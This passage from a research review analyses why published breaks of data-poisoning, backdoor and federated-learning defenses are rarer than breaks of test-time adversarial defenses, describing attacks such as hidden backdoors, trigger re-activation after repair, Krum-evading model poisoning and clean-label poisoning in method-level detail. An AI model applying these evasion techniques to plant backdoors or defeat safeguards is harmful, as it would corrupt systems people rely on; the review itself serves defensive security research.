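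Recent defenses differ just as much in the attacker they assume. In *SCR* (2026), the attacker is a contributor who can alter some of the images they supply, and their labels if necessary. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) lets the attacker change the dataset in any way but gives them no access to anything else, and only its appendix considers an attacker who is aware of the defense. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), which inspects finished models, lets the attacker poison the data, manipulate the training or edit the weights directly. An attacker could fairly break this last defense by editing the weights, but the same attack would not show that *SCR* fails.

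Abad and colleagues found such inconsistencies throughout the 183 papers they reviewed. Their experiments do not share a single threat model because each defense they tested has its own assumptions.

### Knowledge and control

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might know less than theirs does. They grant the knowledge anyway on the principle of "security by design", that a defense should withstand even an attacker who has it. They also point out that a real attacker could plausibly have some of it. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every article from a particular website already knows which inputs matter, and may know them better than the defender does. Cinà and colleagues similarly regard full knowledge as a worst case that often doesn't match practice but is particularly useful for evaluating defenses.

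Attackers can also turn out to need less information than assumed. Earlier theory suggested that a backdoor attacker had to poison a large share of the data or know all the clean examples. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, without that knowledge, a single poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear models and a common kind of neural network. The proof covers undefended training and doesn't establish whether such an example could get past a filter.

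A break that assumes access an attacker couldn't have doesn't refute any claim that a user relies on. For example, if a city photographs its own road signs and trains its own classifier, it learns little about its data filter from an attack in which a hostile contractor trained the network.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about knowledge and the second mainly about control. Once knowledge leaks, every later attacker can use it without further effort, and the owner may never find out. An attacker has to gain control again for each image, device or training run, and the owner can take steps to limit it. Kerckhoffs' principle is therefore a good reason to assume that the attacker knows the defense, its settings and the architecture, but not that the attacker controls half the training data. Fresh random seeds are an exception to what the attacker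 should be assumed to know, because they can't leak before they are generated.

Even when everyone agrees that the attacker's control should be limited, it is unclear what unit to measure it in. Researchers usually state the limit as a percentage of the training data. But Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents for language models of every size they tested, so the percentage needed was far smaller for the largest models, which train on more data. A defense that tolerates a fixed percentage of poison would therefore look stronger as datasets grew, even though the attacker's task stayed the same. For web text, the number of poisoned documents is a better measure of the attacker's effort.

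### An attacker who trains the model

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, give the attacker control of training. The attacker puts a small white square on 5% of the training images, labels them all as one class, and trains the network to hide the difference between these images and clean ones. A second network, the *discriminator* D, tries to tell from an image's latent representation H(x) whether the image carries the square. The classifier f minimizes

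$$L(f(x),y)-\lambda\,L_D(D(H(x)),B(x))$$

where B(x) is 1 if x has the square and 0 otherwise, and L_D is the discriminator's loss. The minus sign means that the classifier does better when the discriminator does worse, and λ sets how much this matters. The discriminator keeps learning at the same time, so the classifier has to remove one telltale difference after another.

Tan and Shokri then ran two filters on the representations from this network, deleted the images the filters flagged, and trained a new network on the rest. The table compares the new network's attack success rate with the rate for a backdoor that nobody had tried to hide. DenseNet and VGG are two kinds of network, and GTSRB is a collection of German traffic sign images.

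| Network and images | Spectral Signatures: ordinary backdoor | Spectral Signatures: hidden backdoor | Activation Clustering: ordinary backdoor | Activation Clustering: hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |

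The designers of these filters did not claim to stop this attacker. In the threat model for Spectral Signatures, the user trains the network. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) presents its method as a way to find poisoned examples in training data, which the owner may have crowdsourced or collected from customers. An owner who uses either filter as intended examines their own network. The "ordinary backdoor" columns cover this situation, and there both filters cut the attack to below 2%. The result for this attacker is a warning to anyone who runs the filters on somebody else's network, but it doesn't refute the claim that the filters can clean training data.

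The third target was the pruning step of Neural Cleanse. It works on a finished model, so a user might well apply it to a downloaded one. The method reconstructs the trigger, then removes the neurons whose average activity differs most between clean and triggered images. Tan and Shokri gave it the exact trigger, which is better than the reconstruction it would have in practice. Their attack retrained the network so that the backdoor neurons responded in the same pattern but at a tiny fraction of their former strength. The activity of those neurons then differed very little in absolute terms, so pruning removed useful neurons first. On a traffic-sign network, accuracy collapsed while the backdoor became more effective. When Tan and Shokri used the discriminator method on CIFAR-10 instead, pruning did eliminate the backdoor, but it also reduced accuracy to 20%, where guessing would give 10%.

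This is a fair but narrow break of a method for repairing models obtained from others. Tan and Shokri did not test whether Neural Cleanse could still find the trigger. They also left out two of their four combinations of network and dataset, because pruning failed on those even against the ordinary backdoor.

Qi and colleagues set aside this attack and five similar ones because each assumes control of training. Their own attack then achieved much the same result by altering only the data. So although the 2019 attack broke neither filter, it was useful evidence about both, because it showed that a network with a backdoor need not have the split that both filters rely on.

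Some papers report, in passing, results against defenses designed for a different threat model. *WaNet* (2021), which presents a backdoor attack that distorts images slightly, acknowledges that the setting for Spectral Signatures "does not match our threat model" but tests that defense anyway. The defense failed to remove the poisoned images. A list of broken defenses compiled from results alone would probably include Spectral Signatures.

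### A backdoor that survives repair

The second dispute is about what the attacker may do after the defense has finished. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) examines eight defenses that repair a backdoored model, six for image classifiers and two for CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Repair often reduced the trigger's success rate to a few percent. Zhu and colleagues asked whether the backdoor was gone or had only stopped responding to the original trigger.

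They first identified the neurons most closely associated with the backdoor, then compared those neurons' activity on triggered images in three models: the backdoored model A, the repaired model D and a clean model C. Their *backdoor existence coefficient* averages the result over the N layers:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

S^{(l)} measures how similar two models' activity is in layer l. The coefficient is 1 if the repaired model still reacts to triggered images exactly as the backdoored model did, and 0 if it resembles the backdoored model no more than a clean model does. The coefficient stayed high for many repaired models whose attack success rate had fallen nearly to zero.

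Zhu and colleagues then searched for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again across many images, with no pixel value moving by more than 0.05. That is about 1.6 times the limit of 0.031 used in many test-time studies. The next table gives averages over seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 98.3% of the time before repair.

| Defense | Original trigger after repair | Altered trigger, attacker sees the repaired model's weights | Altered trigger, attacker can only query the model |
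|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

For CLIP, the altered trigger raised the success rate from 56.8% to 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, and from 26.8% to 80.5% after CleanCLIP, a specialized repair method. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no access to the repaired image classifier and instead tunes the trigger on copies repaired with other defenses. Average success ranged from 70% to 99.5%, excluding FT-SAM. The FT-SAM results are identical, attack by attack, to those for i-BAU when the attacker sees the weights, so one set is probably a copying error.

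However, an altered trigger is also an adversarial perturbation, and such perturbations fool unpoisoned models too. Zhu and colleagues checked this on clean models, using the attack with access to the weights.

| Network and images | Success on clean models | Success on repaired models | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 9 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31 |
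| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 14 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the attack's success in the main results does not require a backdoor. When the attacker could only query the model, the gap between clean and repaired models shrank to about 3 points (57.0% versus 59.9%). The evidence for a surviving backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where repaired models were nearly twice as vulnerable as clean ones. In most cases, models with a higher backdoor existence coefficient were also easier to attack, as one would expect if part of the old backdoor remained.

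The reactivation attack is best understood as a test-time attack that earlier poisoning makes easier, because the attacker has to study the repaired model, or imitations of it, and optimize an input against it. Changing the test input does not by itself put an attack in this category, since every backdoor attacker does that. Qi and colleagues even used a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data, but they chose it beforehand, and their attacker did not need to study the finished model.

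Whether it refutes a defense depends on what the designers claimed. The four defenses in the lower rows of the table largely stopped the planted trigger from working, so a claim to do only that would mostly hold. The Tiny ImageNet result does contradict any claim that a repaired model is as safe as a clean one. The fairest measure of the damage is the difference in attack success rate between repaired and clean models, because a large success rate on repaired models alone would overstate it.

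### How many phones an attacker can control

*Federated learning* trains one model on many devices without collecting their data. A central server sends the current model to the devices, called clients. Each client trains it briefly on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new model. A malicious client can poison its own data or send any update it chooses. Sending arbitrary updates, called *model poisoning*, gives the attacker more power than altering training examples does.

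If the server simply averages the updates, one client can in principle ruin the model by sending enormous numbers. Researchers therefore designed *robust aggregation rules*. The *median* rule takes the median of the clients' values for each weight. The *trimmed mean* discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. *Krum* adopts the model of a single client, the one closest to its neighbors:

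$$i^*=\arg\min_i\sum_{j\in N_i}\|w_i-w_j\|_2^2$$

where w_i is client i's model. With m clients, of which at most c are malicious, N_i contains the m − c − 2 models nearest to w_i. *Bulyan* combines repeated use of Krum with a version of the trimmed mean.

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang, Cao and colleagues attacked these four rules with 20 malicious clients out of 100. Their attack pushes each weight opposite to the direction it would otherwise move. Suppose honest clients would lower a weight, and the trimmed mean discards the top 20 and bottom 20 values. The 20 malicious clients all report values slightly above the highest honest one. The rule discards them, but it also discards the 20 lowest honest values, so the average of the remaining 60 is too high. The error accumulates over hundreds of rounds. Against Krum, the malicious clients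 send nearly identical models, so each model has 19 very close neighbors and looks trustworthy. Koh and colleagues evaded their nearest-neighbor filter in the same way.

These are the error rates for a neural network that reads handwritten digits:

| Rule | No attack | Attacker knows only the malicious clients' data and models | Attacker knows every client's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
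| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Fang and colleagues focused on attacking Krum, and their attack also worked against Bulyan. Extra knowledge helped the attacker only modestly in these tests, but control mattered a great deal. The attacks became effective only when more than 10% to 15% of clients were malicious, and an attacker who could only flip the labels of the clients' data had little success against Krum or the trimmed mean.

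The rules' designers can hardly object to a 20% share of malicious clients, because the guarantee for Krum covers nearly 50% and the one for Bulyan nearly 25%. The attacks did not disprove these guarantees, which describe how the error behaves as the amount of data grows, up to an unspecified constant. Fang and colleagues note that the bounds still hold under their attack, but they showed that the constant can be large enough to make the guarantee of little practical use.

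In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that earlier work on attacks and defenses was unrealistic in assuming that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who controls the updates, which requires breaking into the devices. Fang and colleagues' experiments assumed 20%, which is 2,000 times the second limit.

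"Back to the Drawing Board" estimates that an attacker who buys phones to poison a federated learning system would pay about $25 for each. At that price, 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost over $6 billion, not counting the cost of keeping the malicious code running and undetected. Someone with that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords. Two of the paper's four researchers worked at Google, so they knew a deployed system well but also had some interest in showing that it was safe. The paper's limits on what an attacker can control come partly from surveys and partly from discussions among experts.

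With limits this low, simple defenses were enough. *Norm-bounding* shrinks any update ∇ that is longer than a threshold τ:

$$\nabla\leftarrow\nabla\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|\nabla\|_2}\Big)$$

Even with 1% malicious clients, the best attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings when the server used norm-bounding, the trimmed mean or a variant of Krum. Plain averaging lost less accuracy than the theory predicted, because the server asks only a few clients for updates in each round. If it picks 50 at random and 0.01% are malicious, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. Averaging was still unsafe, since on CIFAR-10 this share of malicious clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%. These tests all used indiscriminate attacks, so they don't show that norm-bounding would stop a backdoor.

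Shejwalkar and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues about the rules. When Shejwalkar's group raised the share of devices the attacker controls to the levels that the rules' designers had claimed to tolerate, the sophisticated rules did no better than norm-bounding. The two groups disagree about whether an attacker can reach those levels. Fang and colleagues argue that an attacker can, by registering fake devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts, and reply that an operator who can't should fix that before using federated learning.

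*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) treats compromised and fake clients as two different threats. Compromised clients are real devices, and an attacker might control some of them in a well-protected system such as Gboard, but probably fewer than 1%. In a less secure system, an attacker can imitate many phones on a single computer, so fake clients can exceed 10% of all clients. The paper also describes an attacker between these extremes, who compromises a few real devices and uses their data to make many fake clients more effective. Houmansadr worked on both papers, so the later one qualifies the earlier argument more than it opposes it.

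*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) is further evidence that the remaining dispute has little to do with what the attacker knows. Its attacker knows neither the defense nor anything about the genuine clients' data or models, and the attack still raised error rates by at least 15 percentage points across five datasets and nine federated learning methods. But it used 240 fake clients alongside 1,200 genuine ones, so an operator who can keep fake clients out can still object that the attack doesn't apply.

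### The count under strict and permissive rules

The list had eleven broken poisoning defenses before these disputes. Under a strict rule, the attacker could know anything that could leak, but an attack would count only if it worked through the training data and any trigger was fixed in advance. A permissive rule would also count attacks by someone who trains the model, changes the trigger after the model is repaired, or controls a fifth of the clients and their updates.

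| Disputed break | Power in dispute | Added under the strict rule | Added under the permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Shokri: three backdoor defenses | Training the model | 0 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues: eight repair methods | Altering the trigger after repair | 0 | 7 |
| Fang and colleagues: four aggregation rules | Controlling 20% of clients and their updates | 0 | 4 |
| Total, including the original eleven | | 11 | 22 |

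Tan and Shokri's attack adds nothing under either rule because all three of its targets were already on the list from other papers. The seven repair methods exclude Neural Cleanse because it was already listed too. They include ordinary fine-tuning, which is arguably a baseline and not a published defense. Without it, the permissive total is 21. The 2024 attack with fake clients could add up to nine defenses, minus any that overlap with Fang and colleagues' four.

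An even stricter rule would bar the attacker from knowing the clean training data or the test data. It would also remove the two defenses that Koh and colleagues broke from the list, leaving at most nine. Such a rule would be hard to justify for a filter on public data, which an attacker can download as easily as the owner can.

The permissive rule doubles the total, which is still well short of the 39 broken defenses in the four large studies of test-time defenses. The difference falls from 28 to 17, so disputes over the attacker's powers could explain a substantial part, but not all, of the gap in these particular lists. The permissive total also covers a wider field because it includes broken aggregation rules from federated learning. The unbroken rules should then be counted too, and there are many that none of these attacks tested.

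## How incentives shape which breaks are published

A published break helps anyone who was about to rely on the defense or build on it. The person who breaks the defense gains much less, and its designers are usually worse off. So researchers probably attack fewer defenses than they could, and some successful attacks may never be published. These disincentives would reduce the number of published breaks in any field, so they help explain the gap between test-time and poisoning defenses only if they are stronger for poisoning.

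People promoting a rival defense are an exception, because showing that older defenses fail helps justify their own. Cinà and colleagues' 2022 table lists four papers, one of which, by Tang and others, also proposes a defense.

### Why weak tests pass

Carlini spent two months with three colleagues on the 2020 group study, then gave three reasons in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) why defenses with weak tests still get published. First, testing is hard, especially for machine-learning researchers who aren't used to thinking like attackers. Second, qualified reviewers are scarce. Each of the three leading machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on adversarial example defenses, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't recognize a weak test. Third, designers have little reason to test strictly, because someone who spends six months building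 a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which is very hard to publish.

Designers have limited time, and nobody requires them to spend it on strong attacks. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose, but he does complain that reviewers favor sweeping claims and reject good papers with a more restricted threat model. This probably makes the accepted defenses easier to refute, because their claims are broader.

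These are one researcher's impressions, and they mainly explain why so many breakable defenses exist, which alone should lead to more published breaks. The shortage of breaks has more to do with how outside researchers are rewarded. In AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues write that other researchers typically don't consider breaking a single defense a "research contribution", so someone who can break only one may have nothing to submit. Published attack papers therefore tend to look for a weakness that many defenses share, as the large group studies did.

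Breaking a defense can be quick. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows Carlini attacking a detector that a leading security conference had accepted. The detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.40 after 72 minutes and 0.017 after less than two and a half hours. Carlini usually writes up a break like this as a short note and moves on. He thinks people greatly overestimate the difficulty, although few of them have as much practice as he does.

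He describes the process as often "purely mechanical", which also makes it suitable for AI agents. The agents in *Claudini* rarely produced a truly new idea, but they still found better attacks by building on existing ones. If agents do most of the work, researchers may publish a break even when the reward is small.

### One defense, four breaks

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes a break that was technically trivial but took months to settle. The broken defense, SABRE, processes an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, had accepted SABRE for 2024. Its designers claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

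A careful reader could have spotted problems without running any code. The designers reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, such an attacker can turn every digit into the same gray square, so no classifier can get more than 10% right. On another dataset, the designers reported higher accuracy under attack than without an attack.

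SABRE seemed robust because one line of code in its designers' tests used BPDA's substitute gradient, although SABRE's real gradient worked better for the attack. When Carlini removed the substitute, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The designers accepted this result and released a repaired version, then two more.

| Version of the code | What the designers changed | What Carlini changed in the attack | Result |
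|---|---|---|---|
| First | | Removed BPDA | 0% accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Rounded the pixel values | Applied BPDA to the rounding | Every attack succeeded on CIFAR-10, and 21% on digits |
| Third, May 2024 | Changed about 300 lines and rounded in a different place | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth, June 2024 | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy |

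In the second version, the designers tried to write a rounding function with a usable gradient, but a bug made the gradient point away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. SABRE does not deserve credit for the low attack success rate on digits, because the rounding made every pixel black or white, and an earlier defense that did only this had limited attacks to a 13% success rate.

After the second break, the designers said they had a further fix but didn't supply it. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and then asked the conference's program chairs for help, also without success. He published on May 6, although several people he respected had tried to talk him out of it. The third version arrived later that month, and he broke it the same day. All four breaks count as one broken defense.

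### What happens to the paper afterwards

A break doesn't necessarily lead to a correction. According to Carlini, SABRE's paper described neither the rounding nor the later changes to the code. He reports that the designers first said the rounding was necessary and had been left out of the code by accident, then later said that the version without it matched the original experiments. This is his side of a private correspondence, but the changes to the code are public.

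Papers can also leave out earlier breaks. SABRE's designers compared it with ME-Net, a similar defense published in December 2019 that Tramèr and colleagues broke two months later. SABRE's designers told Carlini they knew about the break, but they left it out of their paper and didn't try a similar attack on SABRE. A reader of the paper would have thought ME-Net still worked, more than four years after it was broken.

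Designers of a defense have little to gain from amending their paper after a conference has accepted it. Most designers whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues attacked acknowledged the results, but an acknowledgment doesn't by itself change the published paper. If later researchers keep citing a broken defense as though it worked, others have even less reason to spend time breaking one.

### Whether poisoning researchers face stronger pressures

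Carlini's three reasons apply to poisoning too. A designer who breaks their own backdoor filter has as little to publish as one who breaks their own test-time defense. The evidence that incentives differ between the two fields is mostly indirect.

The test-time total depends heavily on a few people. Carlini took part in three of the four large group studies, and those three account for 30 of the 39 failures. By 2024 he had broken over 30 published defenses and, as he puts it, had spent nearly a quarter of his life on such work. Without those three studies, the total would be nine, fewer than the eleven broken poisoning defenses. Other people might have done the same work if he hadn't, but part of the gap may reflect what a handful of researchers chose to work on.

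Carlini finds it strange that dozens of people aren't racing to break defenses from the top conferences, since he thinks hundreds or even thousands of people could. He offers to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next defense published at a leading security conference before he does. The offer covers only defenses against adversarial examples, so breaking a backdoor filter doesn't qualify.

It may also be easier to pick a promising target among test-time defenses. The gray-square argument takes a minute and needs no computer. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues suggested developing automatic "indicators of failure" to identify poor tests of poisoning defenses, and noted that researchers had recently shown how to do this for adversarial examples, so someone looking for a weak poisoning defense had less help.

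Arguments with the designers of poisoning defenses could also take longer. Carlini answered SABRE's third version within a day. If a defense is as slow to test as the one Geiping and colleagues published in 2021, testing each repair could take an attacker another week on one graphics card, and the designers could still object to the powers the attacker is assumed to have. Researchers could reasonably avoid such work, but whether they do so for this reason is conjecture. Many backdoor defenses also take far less time to test.

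### Breaks inside papers about new attacks

Backdoor researchers can also publish a break as a new attack, by inventing a new kind of trigger and showing that older defenses miss it. A list of only the papers written to break defenses will leave these results out.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. Each trigger is meant to work only on its own image, so Neural Cleanse has no single pattern to find. The triggers also evade STRIP, which screens an incoming image by overlaying other pictures on it. The overlay breaks the match between image and trigger, so the model's predictions vary as they would for a clean image.

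In *WaNet*, by the same two researchers, the trigger is a slight bend in the whole image. Neural Cleanse detected the first version because the network had learned to rely on small pixel errors left by the bending. The researchers then added correctly labeled training images with other, random bends, so that only the chosen bend would activate the backdoor, and Neural Cleanse no longer found it. This was effectively an adaptive attack, though it wasn't called one. Qi and colleagues later used correctly labeled trigger images for a similar purpose.

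The attacker controls training in both of these papers. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) allows only small changes to correctly labeled training images, none of which contains the trigger. The attack uses gradient matching to imitate the effect of images with the trigger and the wrong label. It also selects the images with the strongest influence on training and retrains the attacker's own network several times while making the poison. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no defense, the attack worked 85% of the time and the model kept 92% accuracy.

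The table covers the defenses that the three papers test. For *Sleeper Agent*, it gives the attack's success rate, followed in brackets by the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

| Defense | *Input-Aware* | *WaNet* | *Sleeper Agent* | Among the eleven already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Evaded | Evaded | 85% (92%) | Yes |
| STRIP | Evaded | Evaded | 63% (92%) | Yes |
| Spectral Signatures | Not tested | Evaded | 37% (90%) | Yes |
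| Activation Clustering | Not tested | Not tested | 15% (72%) | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Not tested | Not tested | 53% (89%) | Yes, for a different claim |
| Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images don't activate | Evaded | Evaded | Not tested | No |
| Mode Connectivity, which builds a new model between two suspect ones | Evaded | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Mixup, which blends training images | Not tested | Not tested | 70% (91%) | No |
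| Anti-Backdoor Learning, which makes the model unlearn suspicious examples | Not tested | Not tested | 60% (65%) | No |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Not tested | Not tested | 18% (50%) | No |
| Differentially private training, which limits the effect of each example | Not tested | Not tested | 13% (70%) | No |

Nguyen and Tran also report that their triggers escape GradCam, a tool that highlights the parts of an image a network relies on, and *WaNet* reports the same for its triggers. The table omits GradCam because it is a general inspection tool that some defenses use.

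The three papers contain 17 tests of 11 different defenses, but at most six of those defenses would be new to the list. All three papers test Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and every defense tested in *WaNet* is also tested in at least one of the other two. Adding up the reported successes would therefore overstate the number of broken defenses far more than leaving these papers out understates it.

Only some of the six are clear breaks. Mixup and Anti-Backdoor Learning left the *Sleeper Agent* attack working most of the time. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and differentially private training weakened it but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy, so whether they failed depends on how much accuracy their designers promised to keep. Souri and colleagues also acknowledge that Neural Cleanse was not meant for triggers hidden from the training data, and designers of other defenses could say the same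 about theirs.

Under the strict rule, which requires the attacker to work through the training data, the three papers add two to four defenses to the list of eleven, an increase of roughly a fifth to a third. Under the permissive rule, they also add Fine-Pruning and Mode Connectivity, which raises the total on that list from 22 to between 26 and 28, or by roughly a fifth to a quarter. Further papers would add more defenses, but probably fewer each time if they keep testing the same well-known ones.

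The reason researchers present these results this way is less certain. Nguyen and Tran write that their models "easily break" leading defenses, but their title and conclusion are about a new attack. A new trigger counts as an invention and looks more impressive with each defense it evades, while a paper that only broke Neural Cleanse might have seemed too minor to publish. This explanation would fit the observation in AutoAdvExBench, but researchers may instead have found triggers more interesting than defenses.

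The 39 test-time failures exclude side results, such as the many models that did much worse under AutoAttack than their designers had reported. Adding side results only to the poisoning list would therefore make the gap look smaller than it is. Side results also cannot give a fair break rate, because a defense that survives an attack designed for another purpose has not been tested against a serious one.

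## Why no single study has tested poisoning defenses as the 2018 study tested test-time defenses

A group re-evaluation of poisoning defenses would cover more than the few well-known ones that papers about new attacks keep testing. The closest studies so far are Koh and colleagues' attack on five filters and Qi and colleagues' attack on four, but all nine defenses look for unusual training examples. Apparently nobody has yet published an adaptive study of a broad range of backdoor defenses, though researchers have done one for a smaller field, defenses for models that classify the nodes in a graph.

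### What made the 2018 study manageable

Athalye and colleagues chose their targets simply, by taking one conference's uncertified defenses against attackers with full access. Five of the nine used the same dataset (CIFAR-10) and the same limit on the attacker's changes (0.031 per pixel). The other four differed in dataset, limit or measure of distance, so Athalye and colleagues tested each under its own stated conditions.

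All nine defenses in the 2018 study worked with a finished image classifier. Athalye and colleagues could therefore use one standard network per dataset, write their own version of each defense, and measure success in much the same way for all of them. Because seven of the nine relied on a spoiled gradient, a few attack techniques were enough for most of the defenses.

### Which of these conditions poisoning defenses meet

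At first there were too few defenses to test. Abad and colleagues found only seven papers on backdoor defenses at nine leading conferences from 2018 to 2020, when the test-time studies were appearing. But NeurIPS alone had ten in 2022, and the list for NeurIPS 2023 has seventeen entries, so a shortage of papers can't explain why nobody has done such a study since.

A more lasting problem is that a tester who took one conference's papers, as Athalye and colleagues did, would need to build several quite different experiments. The NeurIPS 2023 list has sixteen papers, not counting one duplicate. Judging by their titles, three concern federated learning, three concern language models, and three concern other systems (game-playing and similar agents, object detectors, and models that match images with captions). One is a certified detector and one is a theoretical framework. Only about five are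 ordinary defenses for image classifiers, of which three repair a finished model and two deal with suspicious inputs.

Datasets and code are less of an obstacle. Of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, more than 73% test on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 80% come with code.

The amount of poison is harder to standardize than a limit on pixel changes. Designers most often test with 1% or 5% of the training data poisoned, but some use 0.5% and others 20%. Testing only at the highest share a designer allows isn't enough, because more poison can make an attack easier to detect. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, which sets aside the training images that the network learns fastest and later makes the network unlearn them, against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. With 10% poison, all 500 images it set aside were poisoned. With 5%, all 500 were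 clean, so the defense had nothing useful to unlearn. A careful tester therefore has to try several amounts of poison up to the limit, and each one requires training another network.

Poisoning defenses also differ in what they need to run. Anti-Backdoor Learning needs the poisoned training data, Adversarial Neuron Pruning needs the finished model and some clean images, and CLP needs only the model. A tester who gives every defense clean images gives some of them data they weren't designed to use, but others can't run without clean images. An attacker also needs different strategies to defeat filters, repair methods and detectors.

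Poisoning defenses also have no known flaw as widespread as the spoiled gradient was among test-time defenses. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the network learning poisoned images quickly, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning relies on the backdoor's neurons being unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Qi and colleagues found a weakness that four filters shared, but making poisoned and clean images look alike inside the network doesn't necessarily make a trigger larger or slower to learn, so it might not defeat Neural Cleanse or Anti-Backdoor Learning. Testing a mix of these defenses would probably require several new attacks.

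### Large comparisons with ready-made attacks

The largest comparisons of backdoor defenses avoid that work by running existing attacks. After their survey, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, testing sixteen defenses (fifteen in some passages of their paper) against five attacks. The experiments covered three datasets, four kinds of network, and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

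The five attacks were WaNet; BadNets, which pastes a patch onto the image; Blended, which overlays a faint picture; AdvDoor, which uses an adversarial pattern as its trigger; and Narcissus, which leaves the labels correct. All five were published between 2017 and 2023, and Abad and colleagues do not describe adapting any of them to a defense. WaNet comes closest to an exception, because its designers had changed it to get past Neural Cleanse. The study therefore measures how well defenses generalize to other datasets, networks and known attacks, but not how they would perform against an attacker who had studied them.

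Two of the attacks rarely succeeded on MNIST and ImageNet-1K even without a defense, so they barely tested the defenses on those datasets. AdvDoor succeeded less than 6% of the time on MNIST and less than 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on both. Only BadNets, Blended and WaNet could provide much evidence about the defenses there.

Even so, many defenses did badly on the larger images. The table gives results for some of them on ImageNet-1K with 1% poison, averaged over attacks and networks. Without a defense, average accuracy on ordinary images ranged from roughly 64% to 82% across networks.

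| Defense | What it does | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Looks for a clean subset of the training data | 0.2% | 70.8% |
| BadExpert | Screens inputs | 57.3% | 76.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | Filters the training data | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| Trap and Replace | Traps the backdoor in a part of the network that can be replaced | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| I-BAU | Retrains the model to ignore small patterns that change its answer | 0.9% | 2.1% |
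| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Unlearns suspicious examples | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only Metasift both stopped the attacks and kept the model useful, although on MNIST two other methods, NAD and PDB, held attack success to roughly 10–18% and kept accuracy above 90%. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, attack success also varied widely by chance for more than half of the defenses.

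Few of the failures on ImageNet-1K are breaks in the sense used here. Only about 20% of the papers in the survey test on that dataset, so many designers never claimed their defenses would work there. Abad and colleagues also used each defense's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look weaker than they are. Metasift's good result is just as hard to interpret, because they didn't try to make poison that it would mistake for clean data. These results therefore can't be used to estimate the conditional break rate.

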